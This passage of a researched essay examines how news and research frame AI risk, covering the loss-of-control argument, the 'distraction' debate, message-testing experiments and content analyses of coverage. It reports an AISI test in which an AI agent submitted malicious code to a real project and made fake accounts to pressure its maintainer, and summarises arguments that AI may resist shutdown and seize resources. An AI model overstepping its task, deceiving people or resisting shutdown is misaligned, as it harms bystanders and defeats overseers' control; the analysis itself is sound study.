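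Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark for such systems. To pass, a model would have to treat groups fairly and withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its restrictions. Researchers could then see whether training that improves one result improves the other, worsens it or has no effect on it. That would test Amodei's technical version of the claim more directly than counting co-authors does.

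## Loss of control, and whether warning of it draws attention from present harms

In the loss-of-control account, people can no longer stop using an AI system, whereas an employer who ranks applicants with a language model can stop using it, however biased or hard to interpret it is. The account reached front pages on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Leading AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, agreeing that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

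In Entman's terms, this frame has a problem and a judgement of how serious it is, but no cause or remedy. That made the statement easy to sign, even for people who disagreed about how AI might kill everyone and what to do about the risk. Many readers will have filled in the cause from films such as *The Terminator*.

### From a sentence to a full argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares supplied both a cause and a remedy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline, their argument goes like this:

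1. AI companies are trying to build systems that beat humans at nearly every mental task, and sooner or later one of them will probably succeed.
2. Engineers grow these systems rather than design them. They set up a training process that adjusts a vast quantity of numbers, and nobody can read the resulting system's goals from the numbers.
3. Training on hard problems rewards persistence, so the system comes to act as if it wants things, much as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
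4. What it ends up wanting differs from what it was rewarded for. Evolution gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and humans then invented sweeteners with no energy in them.
5. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people who might switch the system off, so the system has a reason to push humans aside even if it bears them no malice.
6. A system far more capable than humans would win that conflict, and nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

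They propose halting the development of such systems worldwide, because they think one built anywhere would kill people everywhere.

The fourth and sixth steps are the most disputed. Not knowing a system's goals is a good reason to worry, but not evidence that those goals are deadly. Critics point out that language models learn from human writing and mostly do what users ask. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system can understand what people want without making it a goal. The sixth step depends on how suddenly the dangerous abilities appear. If they appear gradually, weaker systems may fail in ways that people survive and learn from.

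A reader who gave four of the steps a 70% chance each, and treated them as independent, would give the conclusion a 24% chance. That is far below the certainty in the title, though few people would accept that much risk on a flight.

### The tool becomes an actor

A COMPAS score has no effect until an official acts on it, and someone at Northpointe, the county or the court is responsible for each stage. In the book, the system itself makes the plans, and people matter mainly because they failed to stop it in time.

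*The Alien in the Room*, a December 2025 episode of the American science podcast Radiolab, presents AI as something close to a creature. The Cambridge researcher Stephen Cave tells the reporter Simon Adler that AI is "profoundly alien". His team had given AI agents tests from animal psychology that required them to find food in a simple virtual world. The agents struggled with objects and gravity and lacked "the common sense of a mouse", although such systems do much better than humans at higher mathematics.

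The episode explains the second step of the argument well. Adler describes a network of 100 light bulbs, wired to 10 more and then to a single bulb that should light up when the picture shows a circle. A mathematical procedure adjusts each of the 1,010 wires until the last bulb is usually right. No one specifies what the middle bulbs should detect. In a network this small, a patient person could probably work out what they had come to detect, but large models have billions of such connections.

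Adler introduces the subject as a debate between people who think AI will "outsmart and destroy us all" and people who think it isn't really intelligent and is "not as big a deal as everyone says". This leaves out most of the critics in earlier chapters, who think that a system with no intelligence, such as Robodebt, can do serious harm.

### A test in July 2026

Until 2026, journalists writing about loss of control had to rely mostly on forecasts, thought experiments and laboratory demonstrations. That year, they could report on something an AI system had done to real people.

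The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI (2026) reported in October that some agents took unsanctioned actions against people who had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

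The institute then replayed the situation in simulation to find out why this happened. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though these were most prominent in Mythos 5.

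This is decent evidence for the third step of the argument. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing a difficult task. The same report contains several reasons for caution:

- AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters, so the conditions were unlike those of public products.
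- In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task without going beyond it.
- The agents did not break out of their test environment, and staff shut down every run within an hour of the alert.
- AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

The behaviour was also uncommon across the whole test, occurring in 10 of 122 runs. But nine of those were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The later steps require an agent that people could not stop, and the test shows only an agent going beyond its task.

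Some headlines omitted these distinctions. The models pursued their assigned task by means nobody wanted, but Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, wrote that they "went rogue", which suggests they abandoned their instructions. Tech Times' *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) attributes cruelty to a system that may have mistaken real victims for imaginary ones. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *UK AI Security Institute catches OpenAI, Anthropic breaches in model tests*, presents two companies as the culprits, while its second headline, beginning "AI agent caught creating fake online identities", presents a piece of software as the culprit. Neither headline mentions the institute's decision to connect the agents to the internet.

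### The charge of distraction

Four weeks after the extinction statement, the scientific journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Its editors called warnings of extinction "fearmongering narratives" and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They also wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine helped technology firms, because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

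The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made a similar case in Scientific American that year, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Their examples of harm included wrongful arrests and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care.

These critics make two claims that need different evidence. The first is that talk of catastrophe reduces concern about the harms AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) calls this the distraction hypothesis. The second is that such talk benefits companies, which it could do by making their products seem immensely powerful and by placing the danger in a future where today's products play no part.

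The second claim applies most obviously to warnings from people like an executive who signs a statement about extinction and goes on raising money. It fits other warnings less well. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, recounts that in September 2026 a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and publicly accused both of acting irresponsibly. It is hard to see how that served either company. Even when a warning is useful to a company, it may still be true.

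### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to Nature with the risk-management principle that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge, so he has a stake in the subject.

If a disaster has probability p and would do damage L, precautions that cost C and prevent it are worth taking when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. A disaster a thousand times worse therefore justifies the same precautions at a thousandth of the probability.

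Price borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas about false positives and false negatives, the same errors at issue in the dispute over COMPAS. An emergency room accepts many false positives because missing a heart attack is so dangerous, while a criminal court accepts false negatives to avoid convicting the innocent. Price thinks the risk of extinction should be treated like a possible heart attack, so the burden of proof falls on people who want to set it aside. He considers Nature's dismissal of the risk "little short of reckless".

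Price suggests commercial aviation as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in 10 million per flight. Even that risk, applied to the whole human population, would mean 800 expected deaths. In a survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI at 5%, which is 500,000 times Price's standard.

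One objection is that the rule would let anyone stop anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price admits that this is a reasonable point in general, but he answers that one has to rely on the expertise of those giving the warning, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Experts' estimates for an unprecedented event may not be very reliable, but the true probability could be higher or lower than they think, and a sceptic would need to be extraordinarily confident to put it below one in 10 million.

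This seems a good answer to anyone who thinks the risk is too speculative to discuss. It is a weaker answer to the charge of distraction, because a real risk can still draw attention away from other real risks. Price responds that people should care about both present harms and loss of control, and that the two are connected. He quotes Cave, the researcher from the Radiolab episode, and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote in 2019 that decisions made now may heavily constrain later ones. For example, a county that gives defendants a right to challenge their scores might find it easier to demand the same of a more capable system. But researchers can test whether people who hear about extinction do go on caring about both.

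### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part more than once. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

In each experiment, the researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. They had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

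Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
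| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and the adjusted values correct for the false positives that so many tests produce.

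The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe. Six of the seven changes in the ratings of immediate harm were increases, though only one of the six was significant. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harm, those ratings should have fallen.

The exception is the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate was +0.11, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 either way, which makes a fall of 0.42 unlikely. But the two results are far enough apart that chance is a somewhat doubtful explanation. Half the people in Study 2 were British, and each participant rated one statement of each type, whereas those in Study 3 were all American and rated every statement. Comparing the British and American halves of Study 2 would be a simple way to look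 for a cause.

The title's claim that existential risk narratives "do not distract" is therefore a little stronger than the paper's results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

Participants in every group also thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Oddly, they rated the impact of the two about equally, even though the existential harms included human extinction and the immediate ones included misinformation and lost jobs. Participants may have given high ratings to anything that sounded bad, in which case the impact ratings are weak evidence of their priorities.

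### News space, money and lawmakers' time

Someone can worry more about extinction without worrying less about biased hiring, and a survey with separate ratings lets her report both. But newspapers have a limited number of reporters, foundations have limited budgets, and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings, so they must choose which risks to cover, fund or examine. Nature's editors and Hanna and Bender were worried largely about those choices, and the subjects of the experiments were not the people who make them.

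The design also leaves out how diversion would happen in a newspaper. An editor with room for five stories about AI might replace three on welfare models with three on extinction, and readers would never see the three that were dropped. The effects in the table seem to be measured against people who read nothing, so they show the effect of adding warnings of catastrophe, not of replacing other stories with them. A comparison with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer, but it would still measure reactions within minutes of reading, while a newspaper's choices accumulate over years.

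Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the 2023 statement and the open letter calling for a pause. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. If the warnings never held much of the public's attention, they can't have taken much from other subjects. But searches don't show what editors printed, which can only be measured by counting articles.

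Lawmakers gave the warnings some of their time. Price notes that the question came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain held a summit on AI safety in November 2023. A three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI later used the extinction message to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians to back safety measures publicly, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a technology founder. In the same Parliament, a committee of MPs examined the Department for Work and Pensions' fraud models and got it to publish its bias analysis. So attention to the warnings did not shut out welfare models, though this does not show how many more hearings those models would have had otherwise.

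The evidence on money is just as patchy, and some of it points the other way. ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global* reports that the Climate Emergency Fund, which supports climate activists, has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI, so this money is going towards a harm AI does now. Companies are also paying for opposing messages. The LessWrong post describes a $125 million political fund aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and a $20 million donation from Anthropic to a group that opposes it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that the industry has a single interest served by talk of extinction.

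A better test would count the committee hours and grants devoted to models used in courts, welfare and hiring before and after May 2023, and compare the change with that for a subject the statement did not affect. The result would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and changed how much attention every kind of AI received.

### Which warnings move people to act

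Since 2025, some people who fear extinction have argued for talking about it less because they think the message fails to produce a movement. Trippenbach and colleagues, who want the public to demand regulation, offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. People may therefore notice a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then dismiss it.

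They discuss an awkward counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected public opinion about nuclear war even though nuclear war is also deadly and hard to imagine. They answer that many viewers remembered the Second World War and had seen pictures of Hiroshima, while nobody has any memory of an AI takeover.

An October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each participant saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and, last, existential risk. The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the worst theme "across all demographics", but that theme ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

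This method ranks messages well but is a poor measure of what people will do. The lowest-ranked message might still be quite persuasive, and finding a message compelling is much easier than writing to a politician. In the same project's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about one of 11 harms and measured their willingness to act. The LessWrong post lists some of the scores, including 100 for environmental harm, 58 for job losses, 38 for damage to relationships and 14 for extinction. The top score of exactly 100 suggests the scale is relative, so the 14 does not mean 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants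 signed a real petition for AI regulation.

The lab adds in the ZNetwork article that anger was the emotion most strongly associated with action. The trial assigned harms at random but not emotions, so people already inclined to act may also have been quicker to get angry.

The lab's article uses the results to urge climate funders to support campaigns against data centres. The lab had listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent funders in an earlier proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. That is a reason to want someone else to repeat the trial, though it doesn't undermine a randomised design with a plan registered in advance.

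The LessWrong post finds the same pattern outside the laboratory. In February 2026, about 300 people in London joined the largest protest yet by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk. In the same period, a petition against a proposed data centre in Pennsylvania got over 1,800 signatures. The numbers aren't comparable, because marching takes more effort than signing a petition, but the petition did stop the project.

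Other researchers have had more success changing people's beliefs with warnings of catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 study of a talk and discussion at Harvard, reports that the audience's median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew less about the subject beforehand tended to shift more. In a pilot by Wilson with 100 people, 79% reported more concern after spending about three minutes with material on catastrophic risks. People who attend a talk on extinction are not typical of the public, and people asked whether a text has changed their minds may say yes to be polite. Still, these results weaken the claim that the public cannot take in such warnings.

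Many people already seem to have taken in the warnings about loss of control. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, which SmarterArticles cites, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. Wiblin (2026) argues in *Feel powerless about AI risk* that large majorities want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue isn't yet "extremely important to them". The warnings may have changed how people think about AI (framing) without moving it up their list of problems (agenda-setting).

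This research gives critics of the extinction message only limited support, because the nearer harms that do well in it are mostly not the ones they write about. Trippenbach and colleagues did not test a message about courts or welfare offices, and they say that stories of AI bias, like extinction, may seem abstract. Social Change Lab did test algorithmic bias, but its article gives no score for it. In AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, a campaigner on present harms also warns against letting AI come across as "this abstract tech thing over there".

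Waging Nonviolence (2025) describes activists rallying around a concrete harm, the wrongful arrest of a man named Williams, and forcing cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition. If this is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 after a false match, the order of events is wrong, because San Francisco had passed its ban eight months earlier.

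## What studies of news coverage have counted

Researchers have to count articles to find out whether warnings of extinction have pushed stories about welfare models out of the newspapers. Several teams have done these counts, called content analyses, for AI, but their categories rarely match the explanations that people argue about. A single category may include both unfair models and offensive chatbots, or both runaway machines and ordinary malfunctions.

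### How a content analysis works

Researchers start by choosing outlets, dates and search words. They then write a coding scheme, a list of questions to answer about every article, such as whether it mentions bias or quotes a company. At least two people code the same batch of articles separately, to check that they interpret the questions the same way.

When a subject is rare, a simple percentage makes their agreement look better than it is. Suppose two coders read the same 100 articles and each finds 10 that mention loss of control, but only 5 articles are on both lists. The coders agree about those 5 and about the 85 that neither picked, so their agreement is 90%, even though each missed half of what the other found. Many researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha:

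**α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ**

Here Dₒ is the share of articles on which the coders disagree, 10%, and Dₑ is the share on which they would disagree if someone shuffled their answers at random, about 18%. Alpha is then about 0.45, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

Software can code far more articles than people can. The older method uses a dictionary, a list of words that count as a mention of a subject. More recently, researchers have given a language model each article and the category definitions and had it pick a category. With either method, researchers compare the software's answers with a sample coded by hand. A good match means the software applies the categories as people would, but the categories may still be badly chosen.

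### The years before ChatGPT

An early American study, *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* by Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), covered five newspapers from 2009 to 2018. Business and technology were the main topics. Articles mentioned benefits more often than risks, but were more specific about the risks.

Nguyen and Hekman used a dictionary of terms to search for four risks in 3,098 articles from The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, published between January 2010 and May 2021. Data bias was the most common, in 931 articles (30%), followed by surveillance in 756, cybercrime and cyberwar in 621, and false information in 279. Data bias appeared in 69% of the articles about governance but 11% of those about technical development.

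The dictionary's words for data bias included "discrimination", "racism" and "sexism", so the software could count an article that mentioned racism in passing the same way as an investigation of a hiring model. The researchers checked 210 articles by hand and found high agreement with the software, but they checked only whether an article referred to a risk, not how much of the article was about it.

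Loss of control was not one of the four risks the study counted, though some stories about it may be in the largest group, 691 articles on robots in culture, which includes science fiction. The study also had no separate count of articles about models that pursue the wrong goal or that officials trust too much.

A few reporters wrote a large share of the coverage. Cade Metz wrote close to 200 articles for Wired and The New York Times, so a change in one reporter's interests could noticeably shift the figures for those outlets.

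### Who gets quoted

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied far fewer articles, but people read all of them. The 208 articles were mainly about AI and appeared in three American dailies between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. Three graduate students coded them on 40 variables, and agreement between coders (alpha) was generally above 0.8. The table shows how many articles emphasised AI's benefits or its costs, which here means any problem or risk.

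| Articles | Number | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| The New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| The Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| Quoted only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Quoted them and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Quoted only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Across the whole sample, 46% of articles emphasised benefits and 37% emphasised costs. That result depends on the Journal, which published almost half of the articles. In the other two papers combined, 46% emphasised costs and 34% emphasised benefits.

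Articles that quoted only people with a stake in the product, such as company staff or university researchers describing their own systems, were far more favourable, but the quotations may not have been the cause. The subject of a story can determine both its sources and its tone, since a reporter covering a product launch will probably call the company and one covering a wrongful arrest will probably call a lawyer.

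The newspaper also mattered. Among New York Times articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% emphasised costs, compared with 43% of the paper's articles overall. At the Journal, the figures were 7% and 27%. Vicsek and colleagues found that the critical reporters in such cases had added negative opinions of their own. There were only 52 of these articles across the three papers, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but they suggest that a reporter who hears only from developers can still write a critical story.

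Of the 208 articles, 155 quoted someone from a company, 134 quoted a researcher, programmer or other expert from outside companies, 35 quoted a politician or official, and 8 quoted an activist. Seven of those 8 articles emphasised costs. The study's source categories do not include people scored by a model, who were central to *Machine Bias*.

The most common complaint, found in 53% of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. Bias, marginalisation and inequality came up in 25%, but this figure doesn't show how many articles discussed models that make decisions about people, since an article about a biased image generator would also count. Another 7% presented AI as a way to reduce bias or inequality. The closest category to loss of control was "unforeseen risk, or run-away train", at 9%. This category includes any unforeseen risk, so the share of articles about loss of control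 was probably lower. Vicsek and colleagues report that only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

### From 921,057 addresses to 12,385 articles

After ChatGPT's release, newspapers published far more about AI than a few students could read. Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to code English-language online news published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa.

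| Step | Articles left |
|---|---|
| Web addresses of articles mentioning any of 40 AI-related terms | 921,057 |
| From sites on an established list of news outlets | 178,172 |
| Text that the researchers could download | 31,252 |
| GPT-4o found an effect of AI | 20,935 |
| GPT-4o found a negative effect | 12,385 |

Paywalls, sign-up pages and dead links caused most of the losses at the third step. At the fourth step, GPT-4o may have missed effects in some articles, since it found an effect in 67% of the articles, while the researchers had found one in 77% of a sample of 300.

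GPT-4o then summarised each negative effect and put it in one of seven categories. The researchers tested this on 300 effects they had coded themselves. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real cases found and has a maximum of 1. The average score was 0.90, and the lowest was 0.76, for human-computer interaction. These are the results for all six countries combined. An article could count in more than one category.

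| Category | Share of the 12,385 articles | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | Inequality, worse jobs, concentrated power, weak regulation, energy use |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 33% | Disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20% | Unfair treatment of groups, unequal accuracy, hate speech and other harmful content |
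| System safety, failures and limitations | 19% | AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities, unreliability, opacity |
| Misinformation | 19% | False or misleading information that AI produces without anyone intending it |
| Privacy and security | 15% | Leaks of personal data, attacks on AI systems |
| Human-computer interaction | 9% | Relying too much on AI, handing key decisions to it |

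The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. They suit a general survey but do not match the four accounts of what goes wrong. The bias account belongs under discrimination and toxicity, which puts a mortgage model that turns down Black applicants in the same category as a chatbot that swears. The wrong-goal and loss-of-control accounts both belong under system safety, as do unreliable chatbots. The undeserved-authority account is split across three categories. A doctor who trusts software too readily falls under human-computer interaction, a secret formula under system safety, and a missing regulation under socioeconomic harm.

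The 19% for system safety therefore does not show how often the news warned of losing control. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, used a scheme with a separate category for existential risks to classify news in English from 27 countries over the same period. Societal risks ranked first and legal and rights-related risks second. Existential risks ranked fifth of six, ahead only of environmental risks. This suggests that loss of control accounted for a fairly small part of the system safety figure, though the two samples differ and not every existential risk involves AI that people cannot stop.

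### Left, right and six countries

In the six-country study, 36.1% of articles from right-leaning American outlets fell under discrimination and toxicity, compared with 24.9% of those from left-leaning outlets. The examples Allaham and colleagues give show the two groups were mostly describing different things. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on Porcha Woodruff, whom police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant after facial recognition software picked out her face. Right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might be biased against conservatives.

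All of these are complaints about bias, but only the mortgage and arrest stories involve decisions about people. The examples suggest that liberal readers hear more about unfair decisions than conservative readers do, though the percentages alone might give the opposite impression.

The articles about system safety differed in a similar way. Left-leaning outlets wrote about weak safeguards, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails", while right-leaning outlets wrote about extinction and losing control of civilisation. This is one of the few hints in these studies about which audiences hear warnings about loss of control, but it comes from selected quotations. The researchers did not count how many articles on each side gave such warnings.

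The right-leaning group is also small, with about 460 articles. Hot Air, NewsBusters and The Daily Caller published roughly three quarters of them. NewsBusters exists to criticise what it considers liberal bias in the media, so its reports of liberal bias in chatbots are unsurprising. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business are in a separate centre-right group.

Earlier research on political differences in coverage, which Allaham and colleagues review, had mixed results. A 2018 study of British news found that right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. A later study of British headlines about AI and ChatGPT found no strong evidence of polarisation.

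The differences between countries are harder to trust. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 26% of the Israeli articles, 24% of the South African ones, 20% of the American ones and 16% of the Indian ones. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the high Israeli and South African figures may reflect the conflicts in the Middle East and the legacy of apartheid. But 190 of the 266 Israeli articles came from The Jerusalem Post, and 148 of the 206 South African ones from the Daily Maverick, so the figures could easily reflect those two newsrooms rather than their countries. The sample also leaves out news in Hebrew, Hindi, Zulu and the other languages that most people in Israel, India and South Africa speak at home.

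### Stories about language models

Some newer studies cover only generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal wrote mostly about its effects on society and the economy. When the newspapers discussed who had caused an ethical problem or should solve it, they pointed to society more often than to individuals. Most of the other studies did not count these elements, which Entman calls causes and remedies. The finding suggests that readers of these newspapers more often see such problems as a matter for institutions than for individual users.

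*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* measures how often reporters write about a language model as something that acts, a subject closer to the loss-of-control account. The study began with 18,032 articles on AI that 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East published from 2022 to 2024. Of the 1,631 that were mainly about language models, 45.5% presented the technology this way, as in "the chatbot wrote an essay", but only 8.8% attributed human-like thinking to it, as in "the chatbot believes".

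An article can use such wording without being a warning. Some reporters repeated companies' descriptions of their products, some used the wording as shorthand, and some used it to mock, for example by calling chatbots "bullshitters". But reporters rarely corrected the impression it gives. About 6% of sentences with a language model as their subject denied that the model could do or think something. How often articles attributed thinking to the models varied by outlet but not by region. Subject matter did vary by region, with more coverage of risk and ethics in Europe and North America and more of education and industry in Asia.

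In this study, articles on AI made up about 0.9% of The New York Times's output. That small share may matter as much for agenda-setting as the balance between bias and extinction within the AI coverage.

### Counting incidents instead of articles

Two public databases count the events reported in the news, so repeated coverage of the same event doesn't inflate the total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the larger one. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort news events related to AI into incidents, in which AI caused harm, and hazards, in which it could plausibly do so. At the start of December 2026, the monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards. The OECD adds that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, so a rising number of reports partly reflects the growth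 in press coverage of AI.

Of the monitor's 17 entries dated 1 December 2026, six are hazards, including a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values, and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Two entries seem to cover the same cyberattack on the Canadian government. One of those also includes a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network, and the monitor classes this as actual harm. A journalist would therefore be wrong to report the monitor's total of 19,533 as the number of harmful incidents AI had caused.

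None of the 17 entries concerned a model that scores or ranks people. One day's entries prove little, but there is a reason to expect few such cases. A deepfake of two actors is news on the day it appears, while a welfare model that flags the wrong parents for years isn't news until a reporter or a court exposes it. Even then, it may get a single entry, however many parents it affected.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts media reports into 14 themes and finds that some have grown as a share of coverage over time, some have shrunk and some rise and fall. It tracks subjects such as synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health.

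The other collection, the AI Incident Database, relies on volunteers to submit news stories. The database's own analysis found that the main topic in 2015 and 2016 was racism and sexism in popular search engines, and that robots and self-driving cars were also prominent. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that since 2023 incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation combined. Researchers who used a language model to sort the database found that reports of malicious use had risen eightfold since 2022, while reports of discrimination fell in 2025.

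That fall does little to support the distraction hypothesis, because the reports that grew were about scams, disinformation and people whose delusions involved a chatbot. If another topic displaced discrimination, it was probably one of those present-day harms rather than extinction. It is also possible that nothing displaced it, and that volunteers submitted fewer stories about discrimination. Booth notes that nobody has fully validated the sorting tool. Simon Mylius, who helped build it, warns that the gradual erosion of rights is less obvious in any single incident but adds up to significant harm.

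### Why the figures don't agree

The three studies with the most detailed results give these figures for the two most disputed accounts:

| Study | Period | Bias or discrimination | Nearest category to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Hekman | 2010 to May 2021 | 30% | None |
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021 to June 2022 | 25% | 9%, with other unforeseen risks |
| Allaham and colleagues (six countries) | January 2022 to October 2024 | 20%, with toxic content | 19%, with unreliability and opacity |

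The studies do not show that news coverage shifted from bias to loss of control, because their percentages are not comparable. The 20% is a share of only those articles that GPT-4o had identified as describing a negative effect, while the other two studies also included articles that reported nothing bad about AI. As a share of all 31,252 downloaded articles, the figure is 8%. That is not comparable either, because an article could enter this larger collection by mentioning a chatbot or virtual reality once, while Vicsek and colleagues kept only articles with AI in the title or first paragraph.

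The tone researchers find also depends on the period and on how much of each article they read. Coverage before ChatGPT mostly stressed benefits. Vicsek and colleagues point out that most later studies used only headlines or parts of articles because of the volume of coverage, and that these studies disagree. Some found more emphasis on risk than before, while one found that positive coverage still dominated. Headlines are an especially poor source for explanations. Those about the hospital model, for example, left out cost, so a count of headlines would record the bias account and miss the wrong-goal account.

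Paywalls affect which newspapers get counted. Vicsek and colleagues used a library database, so they could include The Wall Street Journal, the most favourable of their three papers. Allaham and colleagues could include only pages that their software could download. Forbes supplied more of their American articles than any other site, and the Journal is not among the 18 sites that supplied most of them.

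The choice of search words may matter most for coverage of models that make decisions about people. Nguyen and Hekman searched for "AI" and "artificial intelligence". The 40 terms in the six-country study include "predictive policing" and "automated decision making", but not "algorithm" or "risk score". Both studies could therefore miss articles that describe a court tool as software or a welfare model as an algorithm. A careful reporter would avoid calling the Public Safety Assessment or Robodebt AI, so these studies may undercount the reporting that describes such systems most accurately.

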